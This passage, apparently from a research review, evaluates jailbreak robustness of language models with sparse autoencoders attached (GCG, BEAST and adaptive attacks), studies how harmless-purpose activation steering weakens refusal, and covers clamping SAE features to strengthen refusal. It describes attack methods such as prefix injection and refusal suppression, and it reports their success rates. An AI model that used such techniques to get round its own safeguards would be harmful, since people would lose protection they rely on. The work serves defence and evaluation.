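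The Mistral-7B results are weak evidence either way, because even without an SAE, GCG raised the model's rate of harmful answers only from 48.6% to 53.2%, which could be chance. But GCG worked well on the Llama models without an SAE, raising harmful answers from 18.8% to 49.5% on the 8B model and from 21.6% to 43.1% on the 70B model. With the SAE attached, the same method produced suffixes that made harmful answers less common than they were with no suffix.

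The comparison with BEAST, an attack that uses no gradients, points in the same direction. GCG beat BEAST by 37 and 21 points on the plain Llama models. With the SAE attached, BEAST came out slightly ahead on both (17.0% against 14.2%, and 10.6% against 5.5%). Carlini and colleagues consider this kind of result strong evidence, but the margins here are small enough to be chance.

The suffixes that GCG made for Llama-3.3-70B with its SAE succeeded 42.7% of the time on the model without the SAE, almost as often as suffixes made for that plain version (43.1%). This counts against the simplest masking explanation, that the SAE left GCG without a useful gradient, because such a search probably wouldn't have found suffixes that work this well. Perhaps the suffixes led the modified model to begin the reply the attacker wanted, and it then drifted into a refusal or broken text. Reading the replies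 would settle that, but Saiyed and colleagues publish only the success rates.

Whatever the cause, 14.2% and 5.5% underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Taking the highest of the three columns for each model raises the median for the modified models from 20.0% to 25.0%, compared with 53.2% for the plain ones, so most of the reported gain remains. But 25.0% is a lower limit, because an attacker could use a different method for each request.

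Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it. The published totals give only a wide range for the share of requests that would count. For Llama-3.1-8B with its SAE, the range is 26.1% to 62.8%. The low end applies if the other two methods succeed only on requests that the model already answers without a suffix, and the high end if no two of the three methods succeed on the same request.

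### BEAST was weak from the start

BEAST matters here because it doesn't use gradients, so masking them can't hinder it. But it hardly worked on the unmodified models either. It produced more harmful answers than the plain request on only one of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, and the difference was about two requests (22.5% against 21.6%). It tied on Gemma-2-2B and did worse on the other four. On Mistral-7B, adding a BEAST suffix cut harmful answers from 48.6% to 26.0%.

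So most of these suffixes didn't work as jailbreaks. They seem to have acted as irrelevant text that made a harmful answer less likely. Attaching an SAE lowered the median success rate further, but this mostly reflects how the models respond to a harmful request followed by irrelevant text. It can't show that they became better at resisting an attack that works.

### Medians that don't match

The GCG medians that Saiyed and colleagues report (55.0% and 19.05%) differ slightly from the medians of their per-model results. In those results, every plain model has a higher rate than every modified one, so the exact form of their test (Mann–Whitney) gives a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.0087. The p-value for BEAST does match. The GCG summary presumably comes from a slightly different set of results.

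A figure caption wrongly attributes the medians to suffixes transferred from the plain models. The summary table attributes them to suffixes tailored to each model, which must be right because the median for transferred GCG suffixes on the modified models is 13.85%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion about GCG, since they are small and the p-value is conservative.

### What the longer search answers

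Saiyed and colleagues anticipated the objection and deny that masking explains their results. They point to the preserved gradients and to BEAST. They also tested whether a longer search would overcome the SAE by running GCG for 500 and for 1,500 steps on the same 50 requests.

| Model | Suffix made on | Run on | 500 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | With SAE | 10% | 4% |
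| Gemma-2-9B | With SAE | Plain | 32% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With SAE | With SAE | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | With SAE | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With SAE | Plain | 24% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With SAE | With SAE | not reported | not reported |

They conclude that the bottleneck "is not easily bypassed by longer optimization alone". The numbers support only the narrower claim that optimising for longer against the plain model doesn't help against the modified one. There was little reason to expect it to help, because the extra steps fit the suffix more closely to the plain model and may well make it less effective against any other model.

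The table is missing the Llama rows that bear on masking, in which the attacker searches for longer with the SAE attached and then attacks that same model. This gap is more serious because the search was still improving a great deal at 500 steps, where Saiyed and colleagues stopped it for their main results. When tested on the plain model, suffixes made with the SAE attached succeeded on 12 of 50 requests after 500 steps and on 32 after 1,500.

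This also suggests that the gradient through the Llama SAE can still guide an attack, but that the attack takes longer. If so, part of the apparent robustness may disappear when the attacker runs a longer search. This is uncertain because the longer search may have produced suffixes that work only on the plain model, as happened with Llama-3.3-70B.

The evidence for a real effect is stronger for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. The tailored attack clearly beat the alternatives, as expected, but still succeeded only about half as often as on the plain models. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar pattern. Suffixes made with its SAE attached succeeded 56.6% of the time on the plain model, close to the 58.8% for suffixes made without the SAE, but only 38.2% of the time on the model with the SAE. The search through the SAE evidently found effective suffixes, yet the modified model still gave fewer harmful answers.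 This drop could reflect resistance or lost capability. It is also unclear whether the Gemma models had been trained to refuse at all.

### Autoencoders as defences for image classifiers

Researchers have tried before to remove an attacker's changes with an autoencoder. *MagNet* (2017) describes a defence for image classifiers that rejects images too unlike normal ones, for example because an autoencoder reconstructs them badly. It then replaces the remaining images with their autoencoder reconstructions before classifying them. The defence did well against several standard attacks. Accuracy on normal images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% for handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% for small colour photographs.

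MagNet's defence was broken within the year. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports that adversarial images defeated it with only slightly larger changes than before. The attackers didn't need access to the original autoencoders, because images made against their own copy of the defence also fooled the original. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that strengthened versions stopped one family of attacks but stayed vulnerable to another. One version let through about half of the images from the second family.

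MagNet is an imperfect comparison for SAEs because it reconstructs the input, while an SAE reconstructs an activation inside the model. Saiyed and colleagues also gave their attacker full access to the SAE from the start, which makes their test stricter than MagNet's original one. MagNet still shows that a reconstruction can remove the disturbances in one set of tests but let through others that an attacker has chosen with the reconstruction in mind.

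Most later defences for image classifiers also turned out to be ineffective against stronger attacks, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Its examples of defences that are hard to evaluate include those built on activation functions with jumps. A defence can also be interpretable without being robust. The one examined in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) had gradients that made visual sense to people, but very little robustness. The researchers argue that after so many failures, a new defence needs strong evidence.

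The idea behind a defence may still have value after a failed evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences and acknowledges that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness.

### Language model defences in 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models, attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) with methods adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On HarmBench, the collection that Saiyed and colleagues also used, the rate reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence that fine-tunes the model.

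None of the 12 defences puts an SAE's reconstruction into the model, so these results aren't direct evidence about substitution, but they are relevant to the choice of attacks. Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers for running generic attacks such as GCG with a small budget and without adapting them to the defence. They also consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because text is made of discrete tokens and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Saiyed and colleagues did better than many by letting GCG optimise through the SAE, but their attacks were otherwise standard.

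People often succeed where automated attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every case in a subset of the tests, while an automated search broke 69% of that subset. No one has reported a similar exercise for a model with an SAE attached. The closest substitute is the set of ready-made jailbreaks that Saiyed and colleagues tried, where the SAE helped according to one of three judges.

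A defence that only slows attackers down may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, but they accept that imperfect filters are useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks. An SAE that makes GCG take three times as long might be useful in the same way. But that would be a much weaker claim than the one about a bottleneck, and a developer who attached an SAE to study a model would be wrong to conclude that the model had become safer against a patient attacker.

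### The missing measurement

Measuring how often tailored suffixes succeed on the modified models after a longer search would settle whether the added robustness is real. Most of the work seems to be done already. Saiyed and colleagues made suffixes over 1,500 steps against Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with their SAEs attached, then ran them on the plain models. Running the same suffixes on the models with SAEs attached would fill the two missing rows.

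If the attack success rate for the modified Llama-3.1-8B rises above that of a plain request and approaches the rate for the unmodified model, most of the apparent robustness came from a search that stopped too early. If it levels off far below the unmodified model's rate, even with more steps and under a gradient-free attack that clearly works on the unmodified model, gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. One would still need to rule out lost capability by checking that the modified model answers harmless requests properly.

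## Can steering for a harmless purpose weaken refusal?

Developers steer models to change the tone, topic or format of their answers. These aims have nothing to do with safety, but some of the vectors make a chat model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and others make it refuse more. Unlike substitution, steering keeps the whole original activation, so these changes come from the added vector alone. In experiments on open-weight models, the changes in refusal range from a few percentage points to more than 50, and they are largest when the user also attempts a jailbreak.

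### Random vectors and harmless features

The simplest test is to steer with random vectors, which have no purpose. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added such vectors to chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard collection. Random steering raised the rate at which models complied from 0% to between 1% and 13%, according to the revised version (February 2026). The first version (September 2025) gave a range of 2% to 27%.

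The strength of the steering also changed between the versions. Korznikov and colleagues express it as a multiple $c$ of $\mu$, the average length of the activations at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,v, \qquad \lVert v\rVert = 1.$$

The same vector is added at one layer to every token of the prompt and the reply, except special markers. At $c = 1$, the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

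The first version reports tests a third of the way through the network, with $c = 2$ for Llama-3-8B and $c = 1.5$ for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful compliance rate, averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all the requests, was 17% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The 27% in the headline matches Llama's rate for one category, malware and hacking. The revised version reports tests halfway through the network, with $c = 0.75$ for Llama-3.1-8B and $c = 0.5$ for Qwen2.5-7B. The lower strengths probably explain much of the fall in the headline range, although the layer and the Llama model changed too.

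Middle layers were the most vulnerable. In Llama-3-8B, the effect peaked at layer 15 of 32 and dropped sharply in late layers. The models also tolerated different amounts of steering. On a single request about making a bomb, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 4% with $c = 1$, while Llama-3-8B reached 8% with $c = 2$. Stronger steering doesn't always produce more harmful answers, because too much steering makes the text incoherent, and the judge, a language model, had instructions to count incoherent text as safe. People who checked 100 of the answers it had labeled harmful agreed with it on 94.

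Korznikov and colleagues then replaced the random vectors with features from Goodfire's SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, from which the company had deleted features it considered toxic. Steering with the remaining features still raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than steering with random vectors. One of the most harmful features represented brand identity, which a developer might well steer towards to control writing style.

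In the revised version, 817 of 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request, and 353 did so for at least five (down from 668 in the first version). Even a low average rate would make the first count high. If every feature had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer to each request, about 87% of features would produce at least one across 100 requests. The 817 figure therefore doesn't show that most features are dangerous in themselves.

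The spread of failures also suggests that steering disturbs the model in a general way. Even the most harmful feature made the model comply with only 35 of the 100 harmful requests, and a feature that worked on one category of harm was rarely much more likely than average to work on another. A developer therefore can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

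### Steering towards compliance or JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors that a developer might want to use. One makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The attacker in these tests could only send prompts and had no control over the steering.

To build the compliance vector, Xiong and colleagues paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They found the main direction separating the activations for refusals from those for helpful answers, and steered towards the helpful side. For the JSON vector, they averaged the difference between activations on the same request with and without an instruction to use JSON.

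The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of the vectors in the chat versions of three models. The refusal rates for harmful requests are based on questions from SORRY-Bench, another collection of requests that models should refuse.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Refuses harmless requests, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
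| Writes valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Writes valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| Refuses harmful requests, unsteered | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Refuses harmful requests, compliance vector | 83% | 30% | 68% |
| Refuses harmful requests, JSON vector | 86% | 83% | 85% |

Llama-3-8B had the worst trade-off. It refused only 2% of harmless requests without steering, so the compliance vector could improve little, yet steering lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 56 points. The size of this drop depends on the judge, however. With a smaller classifier as the judge, the rate fell by 14 points, from 25% to 11%.

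Steering also raised the harmful compliance rate on 400 plainly worded HarmBench requests. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 2% to 38.5% (an appendix gives 4% and 36%), and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. CoP, an automated attack that rewrites a request using combinations of persuasive techniques, succeeded against unsteered Llama-2-7B 77% of the time. The rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests. With the JSON vector, PAIR succeeded on two more requests and TAP on three, which could easily be chance.

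The compliance vector points from refusals towards helpful answers, so it is close to a refusal direction with its sign reversed, even though all the instructions behind it were harmless. This makes the compliance results less surprising. Xiong and colleagues also looked for a steering strength that kept answers to harmless questions good and refusals low, but they measured those refusals on harmful questions, so they partly selected for the effect they reported. The JSON vector is a better test of steering for an unrelated purpose, and its effects were smaller.

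### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage at two levels. The first concerns how a reply begins. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(y\mid x) = P(y_{\le k}\mid x)\; P(y_{>k}\mid x,\, y_{\le k}).$$

Here $y_{\le k}$ is the first few tokens and $y_{>k}$ is the rest. A chat model usually refuses at the start, with words such as "I can't". If steering makes a different opening more likely, such as "Sure" or the bracket that begins a JSON object, the model tends to continue in a way that fits that opening. Steering towards JSON could therefore weaken refusal just by making the usual first words of a refusal less likely.

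To test this, Xiong and colleagues collected 125 harmful answers written by another model. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the steered and unsteered models. For both vectors, it was highest over the first few tokens and then levelled off. This shows where the predictions changed but not which words became less likely. The paper's sample replies give some evidence about the words, since steered replies open with agreement or with JSON where the original model refused.

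The second level concerns the activations. Harmful and harmless requests normally occupy separate regions of activation space, and Xiong and colleagues argue that steering moves harmful requests towards the harmless region. They projected activations from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B onto a two-dimensional map and drew a line between the two groups. Steering with the compliance vector put 60.8% of harmful requests on the harmless side of the line, and steering with the JSON vector put 58.2% there.

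These percentages are weak evidence that crossing the boundary causes compliance. The projection method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues call the boundary illustrative. The two vectors also moved nearly the same share of requests across it, but one lowered refusals by 56 points and the other by only 3 in the same model. If crossing the boundary caused compliance, the two effects should have been much closer. Measuring the shift along a harmfulness direction in the full activation space would be a fairer test.

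### Overlap with the refusal direction

A steering vector has a direct way to affect refusal if it points partly along the refusal direction $\hat r$. Adding a vector $v$ changes the refusal signal by

$$\hat r\cdot v = \lVert v\rVert \cos(v,\hat r),$$

so the cosine similarity between the two vectors gives the sign of the change.

Suppose an activation has three entries, $h = (3, 4, 0)$, with $\hat r = (1, 0, 0)$, and the model refuses when the signal $\hat r\cdot h$ is above 2.5. The signal is 3, so the model refuses. A developer then adds $v = (-1.2,\ 0,\ 1.6)$ to $h$. This vector has length 2 and a cosine of −0.6 with $\hat r$, so the signal falls from 3 to 1.8 and the model complies.

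The vector $(1.2,\ 0,\ 1.6)$ has the same length but a cosine of +0.6. It raises the harmful request's signal to 4.2, so the model refuses that request more firmly. It also raises a harmless request's signal from 2 to 3.2, so the model now refuses that request too. If the third entry controls the style the developer wanted, both vectors change the style equally, and a developer who checks only the style would not notice their different effects on refusal.

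In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this relationship in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination. For each vector, they paired multiple-choice questions with the answer that shows the behaviour and with the opposite answer, then averaged the difference in activations. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, using plain requests and two simple jailbreaks. Prefix injection tells the model to begin with a given sentence of agreement, and refusal suppression forbids apologies and words such as "cannot".

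Steering changed the attack success rate (ASR) by between −50 and +57 percentage points, depending on the model, behaviour and attack. On plain requests, the changes were typically under 15 points. In an illustration at the start of the paper, however, Qwen 14B's ASR rises from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak. The average change for that model on plain requests was 3.3 points, so the 42% is at best an extreme case.

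The effects of steering towards a behaviour were hard to predict from its name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also lowered the attack success rate, but this is hardly a gain in safety because it made the models refuse many more harmless requests too.

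Cosine similarity predicted the effects much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how many points the success rate rose per unit of steering strength, then fitted a straight line predicting that increase from the vector's cosine similarity with $\hat r$. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean a perfect prediction, and the slope is how much the predicted increase changes when the cosine is higher by 1.

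| Model | Plain requests: correlation | Plain requests: slope | Prefix injection: correlation | Prefix injection: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | −22 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.95 | −18 | −0.93 | −37 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −52 | −0.93 | −82 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −27 | −0.92 | −125 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −20 | −0.95 | −181 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −29 | −0.94 | −193 |

Real cosines are far smaller than 1, so a difference of 0.1 is a more useful guide. For Qwen 14B, that difference corresponds to about 18 points per unit of steering strength under prefix injection, but only 2 on plain requests.

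Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. That holds for the Qwen models under attack, but the slopes barely change with size on plain requests. Each line is fitted to only nine vectors. Still, the correlation is strong in five of the six models under every condition, which would be unlikely by chance.

### Removing the overlap

If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should make a steering vector safe. Li and colleagues subtracted from each steering vector $v$ the part that lies along the refusal direction $\hat r$, which leaves $v - (\hat r\cdot v)\,\hat r$. In the small example, this turns $(-1.2,\ 0,\ 1.6)$ into $(0,\ 0,\ 1.6)$, so the signal stays at 3 and the model refuses as before.

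The subtraction helped much less in the real models. Averaged over the three kinds of request, it reduced the change in success rate by 11% for Qwen 3B and by between 15% and 25% for the others. Under prefix injection, for example, steering changed Qwen 14B's success rate by an average of 20.6 points before the subtraction and 17.4 points after it.

So the cosine predicts the effect very well, but the overlap it measures causes only a small part of that effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as other work has found, and that later layers may rebuild a component along $\hat r$ after the subtraction. A vector that opposes $\hat r$ may also tend to oppose the other directions. The cosine would then predict the effect well partly because it also reflects conflict with those directions.

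### Harm without overlap

The effect of random vectors on refusal needs another explanation, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random vector and that direction is typically about 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, barely more than chance. They suggest that these features interfere with nonlinear parts of the computation, but don't identify which.

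Normalisation is one possible explanation for why harmless steering can weaken refusal. Each layer of these models rescales the activation to a standard size before processing it, so the effect of the refusal signal depends on its share of the whole activation. Adding a long vector makes the activation longer, which reduces the share of everything else in it, including the refusal signal, even if the vector has nothing to do with refusal.

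In the earlier example, the activation $h = (3, 4, 0)$ has length 5 and a refusal signal of 3, so the signal's share of the length is $3/5 = 0.6$. Adding $(0, 0, 5)$, which is perpendicular to the refusal direction, leaves the signal at 3 but increases the length to $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1$, so the share falls to 0.42. If the later layers produce a refusal only when the share is at least 0.5, the model now complies.

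For a vector perpendicular to the activation and $c$ times as long, the share is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is 0.45 at $c = 2$, 0.8 at $c = 0.75$ and 0.89 at $c = 0.5$. At the strengths in the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, this alone would roughly halve the refusal signal. At those in the revised version, it would remove a fifth or less, enough to matter only for requests that the model was already close to answering. No experiment has isolated this effect, and it can't be the full explanation, because it weakens everything else the activation represents by the same factor.

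A model that complies with no harmful requests before steering can only get worse, as is also the case with Gaussian noise. Small increases in compliance under random steering are therefore real, but less remarkable than they seem.

### Vectors from a badly trained model

Steering can also spread bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Researchers had already seen this happen with training, where it is called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code, some models gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming.

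Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could do the same without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as the steering vector and added it to the original model. They counted an answer only if it was harmful and coherent.

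Before steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave no such answers to either of two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. After steering, it gave them to 23% of StrongREJECT requests and 35% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned model itself. Steering raised the rate in all six models tested, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The increase was largest in Qwen2.5-32B, where the rates reached 58% and 62%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because a second experiment on Qwen3.5-27B with the same stated layers and strength gave 34% on StrongREJECT instead of 23%.

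This study doesn't show that harmless steering is dangerous, because the vectors that raised the rate of harmful answers came from harmful training data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips). When Cao and colleagues derived a control vector from secure code in the same way, the steered model gave no harmful answers to either set, and practically all its replies were coherent.

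The practical risk is in using vectors that other people made. Someone who downloads a vector described as changing a model's coding style can't tell from the description whether it came from secure or insecure code. A fine-tuned model and the vector taken from it can also evidently differ a good deal in safety. The model trained on secure code gave harmful answers (10% and 15%), but steering with its vector did not lead to them.

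### Learning which part to remove

Subtracting the known refusal direction leaves most of the damage in place, so a later method learns what to subtract. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for a direction $b$ of length 1 and remove it from the steering vector:

$$v^* = v - (b\cdot v)\,b.$$

They choose $b$ to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. During training, they measure readiness to refuse from the probabilities of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", in the first four tokens of the reply. They also impose two constraints: the new vector's effect on the target behaviour must stay close to the original vector's, and the new vector must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely. The method increases a constraint's weight when the current solution breaks that constraint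 and reduces it otherwise.

The experiments tested steering vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness with seven kinds of harmful prompt, including three types of attack not used in training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| | Qwen2.5-7B: mean | Qwen2.5-7B: worst | Qwen2.5-14B: mean | Qwen2.5-14B: worst | Llama-3.1-8B: mean | Llama-3.1-8B: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
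| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

On average, removing the learned direction undid 93% of the increase in Llama-3.1-8B and more than 100% in the Qwen models. Removing the ordinary refusal direction undid only 13% to 45%. In the worst case for Llama, removing the learned direction lowered the rate from 51.2% to 8.3%, while removing the ordinary one did not lower it.

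Li and Kasneci report that the corrected vectors preserve the original steering effect and barely change the rate of false refusals. How much of the effect remains depends on a tolerance they set by hand, choosing the smallest value that restored safety to near its original level while keeping the intended effect. A vector whose effect depends more on the harmful component could therefore lose more of that effect.

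They conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. The results support this for three behaviours chosen because they respond well to steering, but the search can do more than remove a harmful component. Subtracting one freely chosen direction can turn $v$ to point anywhere within 90 degrees of its original direction, though it may also change its length. The search can therefore find a different vector that has a similar effect on the target behaviour and also encourages refusal. This seems to have happened with Qwen-7B, because the steered model ended up harder to jailbreak than the unsteered one. The training objective rewards that outcome, since it keeps improving as refusals become more likely than they were without steering.

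A developer who wants a useful vector may not care which description is right. The answer matters more for claims about how models represent safety, because a successful replacement is weaker evidence for those claims than a successful removal.

Better data can also help, at least with compliance vectors. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. Llama-3-8B complied with 4% of plain harmful requests without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Under the CoP attack, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%, respectively. With the new vector, the model still refused only 1% of harmless requests. This is a preliminary test on one model, but the method needs no optimisation and adds very little work.

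### Are these strengths realistic?

The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* tested vectors twice as long as the activations they modified. That is an extreme intervention, and a careful developer would probably notice the damage to the model's writing. This fair objection applies less to the revised version, which used vectors half or three-quarters as long as the activation, though these are still large additions. At those strengths, 387 of 1,000 random vectors led Llama-3.1-8B to answer at least five of the 100 harmful requests, and 313 did so in Qwen2.5-7B.

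Korznikov and colleagues also tried the brand identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service, at the service's default strength. They print harmful answers to five requests, including some answers that begin with a disclaimer and then comply. So steering at a strength the company had chosen for ordinary use could get past the safeguards. But the researchers picked a feature they already knew to be harmful and don't give a success rate, so the demonstration can't show how often this would happen to an ordinary user.

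Steering Llama-2-7B with the JSON vector raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. This increase is harder to attribute to excessive steering strength, because the method adjusts the strength at each token. It adds just enough to bring the activation along the JSON direction to its average level when a user asks for JSON. Along that direction, the steered activation therefore stays within the range the model normally produces.

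The behaviour vectors that Li and colleagues tested also stayed near a natural scale, since a strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two kinds of answer. They checked general ability with MMLU, and the scores of the two largest Qwen models fell by at most about 3 points, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the rise in successful jailbreaks for those models. The check is less useful for some other models. Gemma-7B, for example, scored 22% even without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score can't show whether steering damaged its general ability.

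The objection is strongest against the study of emergent misalignment, which has the most detailed data on strength. At a strength of 1, the vector equals the average shift that fine-tuning produced at a given layer. Cao and colleagues used 3 in their main experiments and added the vector at several layers. When they varied the strength in Qwen3.5-27B, with the vector added at each of the first 16 layers, the share of coherent harmful answers changed as follows:

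| Strength | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent harmful answers | 0.3% | 8.6% | 37.4% | 12.8% | 0% |

At a strength of 1, steering had almost no effect. Harmful replies became less common above 2.5 because the model was losing the ability to write, not because it had become safer. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 replies were still coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent.

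Increasing the steering strength by a quarter caused the rise from 8.6% to 37.4%. If a developer tests a vector at one strength and later increases it slightly because the intended effect seems too weak, the model could therefore be much less safe than the one they tested.

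## Can interpretable features be used to strengthen refusal, and at what cost?

Amplifying the right SAE features makes a chat model refuse more harmful requests, including many jailbreaks. In an early test on a small model, the same change also made the model refuse harmless requests and fail at arithmetic. A later method changes many more features, chooses them differently and does less damage. But it improves safety only slightly when its side effects are small, and a safety reminder in the prompt achieves a good part of that improvement.

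### Clamping one refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that already had extensive safety training. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 24,576 features and 32 active per token. When they clamped a feature, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

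To find candidate features, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features fired while it refused. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the reply. They then clamped the candidates' activations to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts that shares its name with the classifier. Five features raised refusals, and feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

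The table compares clamping this feature, at each of two values, to putting a safety instruction in the system prompt. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Crescendo is a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems.

| | No steering | Safety instruction | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
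|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses safe prompts (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refuses safe prompts (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attack success rate | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

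Clamping the feature clearly strengthened refusal, including against an attack not used to choose the feature. But it mostly made the model refuse more prompts of all kinds, and did not make it better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. Without steering, the model refused unsafe WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. The gap was 50 points with the feature clamped at 10 and only 28 points at 12.

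This is expected because clamping a rarely active feature adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt, whether harmful or harmless.

The drop in benchmark scores is more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so the scores fell because it got more of them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, and scores fell in every group of subjects, including maths. The damage must come from changing the feature, because the reconstruction error was added back.

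Strongly amplifying a single feature seems to damage a model's general abilities, whether or not the feature is related to safety. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy as a control, benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. In one reply, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This control makes the explanation in the paper's abstract, which suggests that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities, less convincing.

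In a repeat of the test on Llama-3.1-8B, clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.65%. The model also refused 60.65% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 8%. This figure is identical to the steered GSM8K score, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### Finding what a jailbreak changes

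CC-Delta (Assogba et al., February 2026) starts from how a jailbreak changes a model's activations. Suppose a model refuses the request "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answers when the same words appear inside a role-play template. Any change in the features on those words must come from their context.

The method takes pairs of prompts, one with the plain request and one with the request inside a jailbreak. It finds the tokens of the request in both, runs the SAE on them and averages the feature values over those tokens. For pair $i$, the difference is

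$$\Delta^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_t^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \tilde z_t^{(i)},$$

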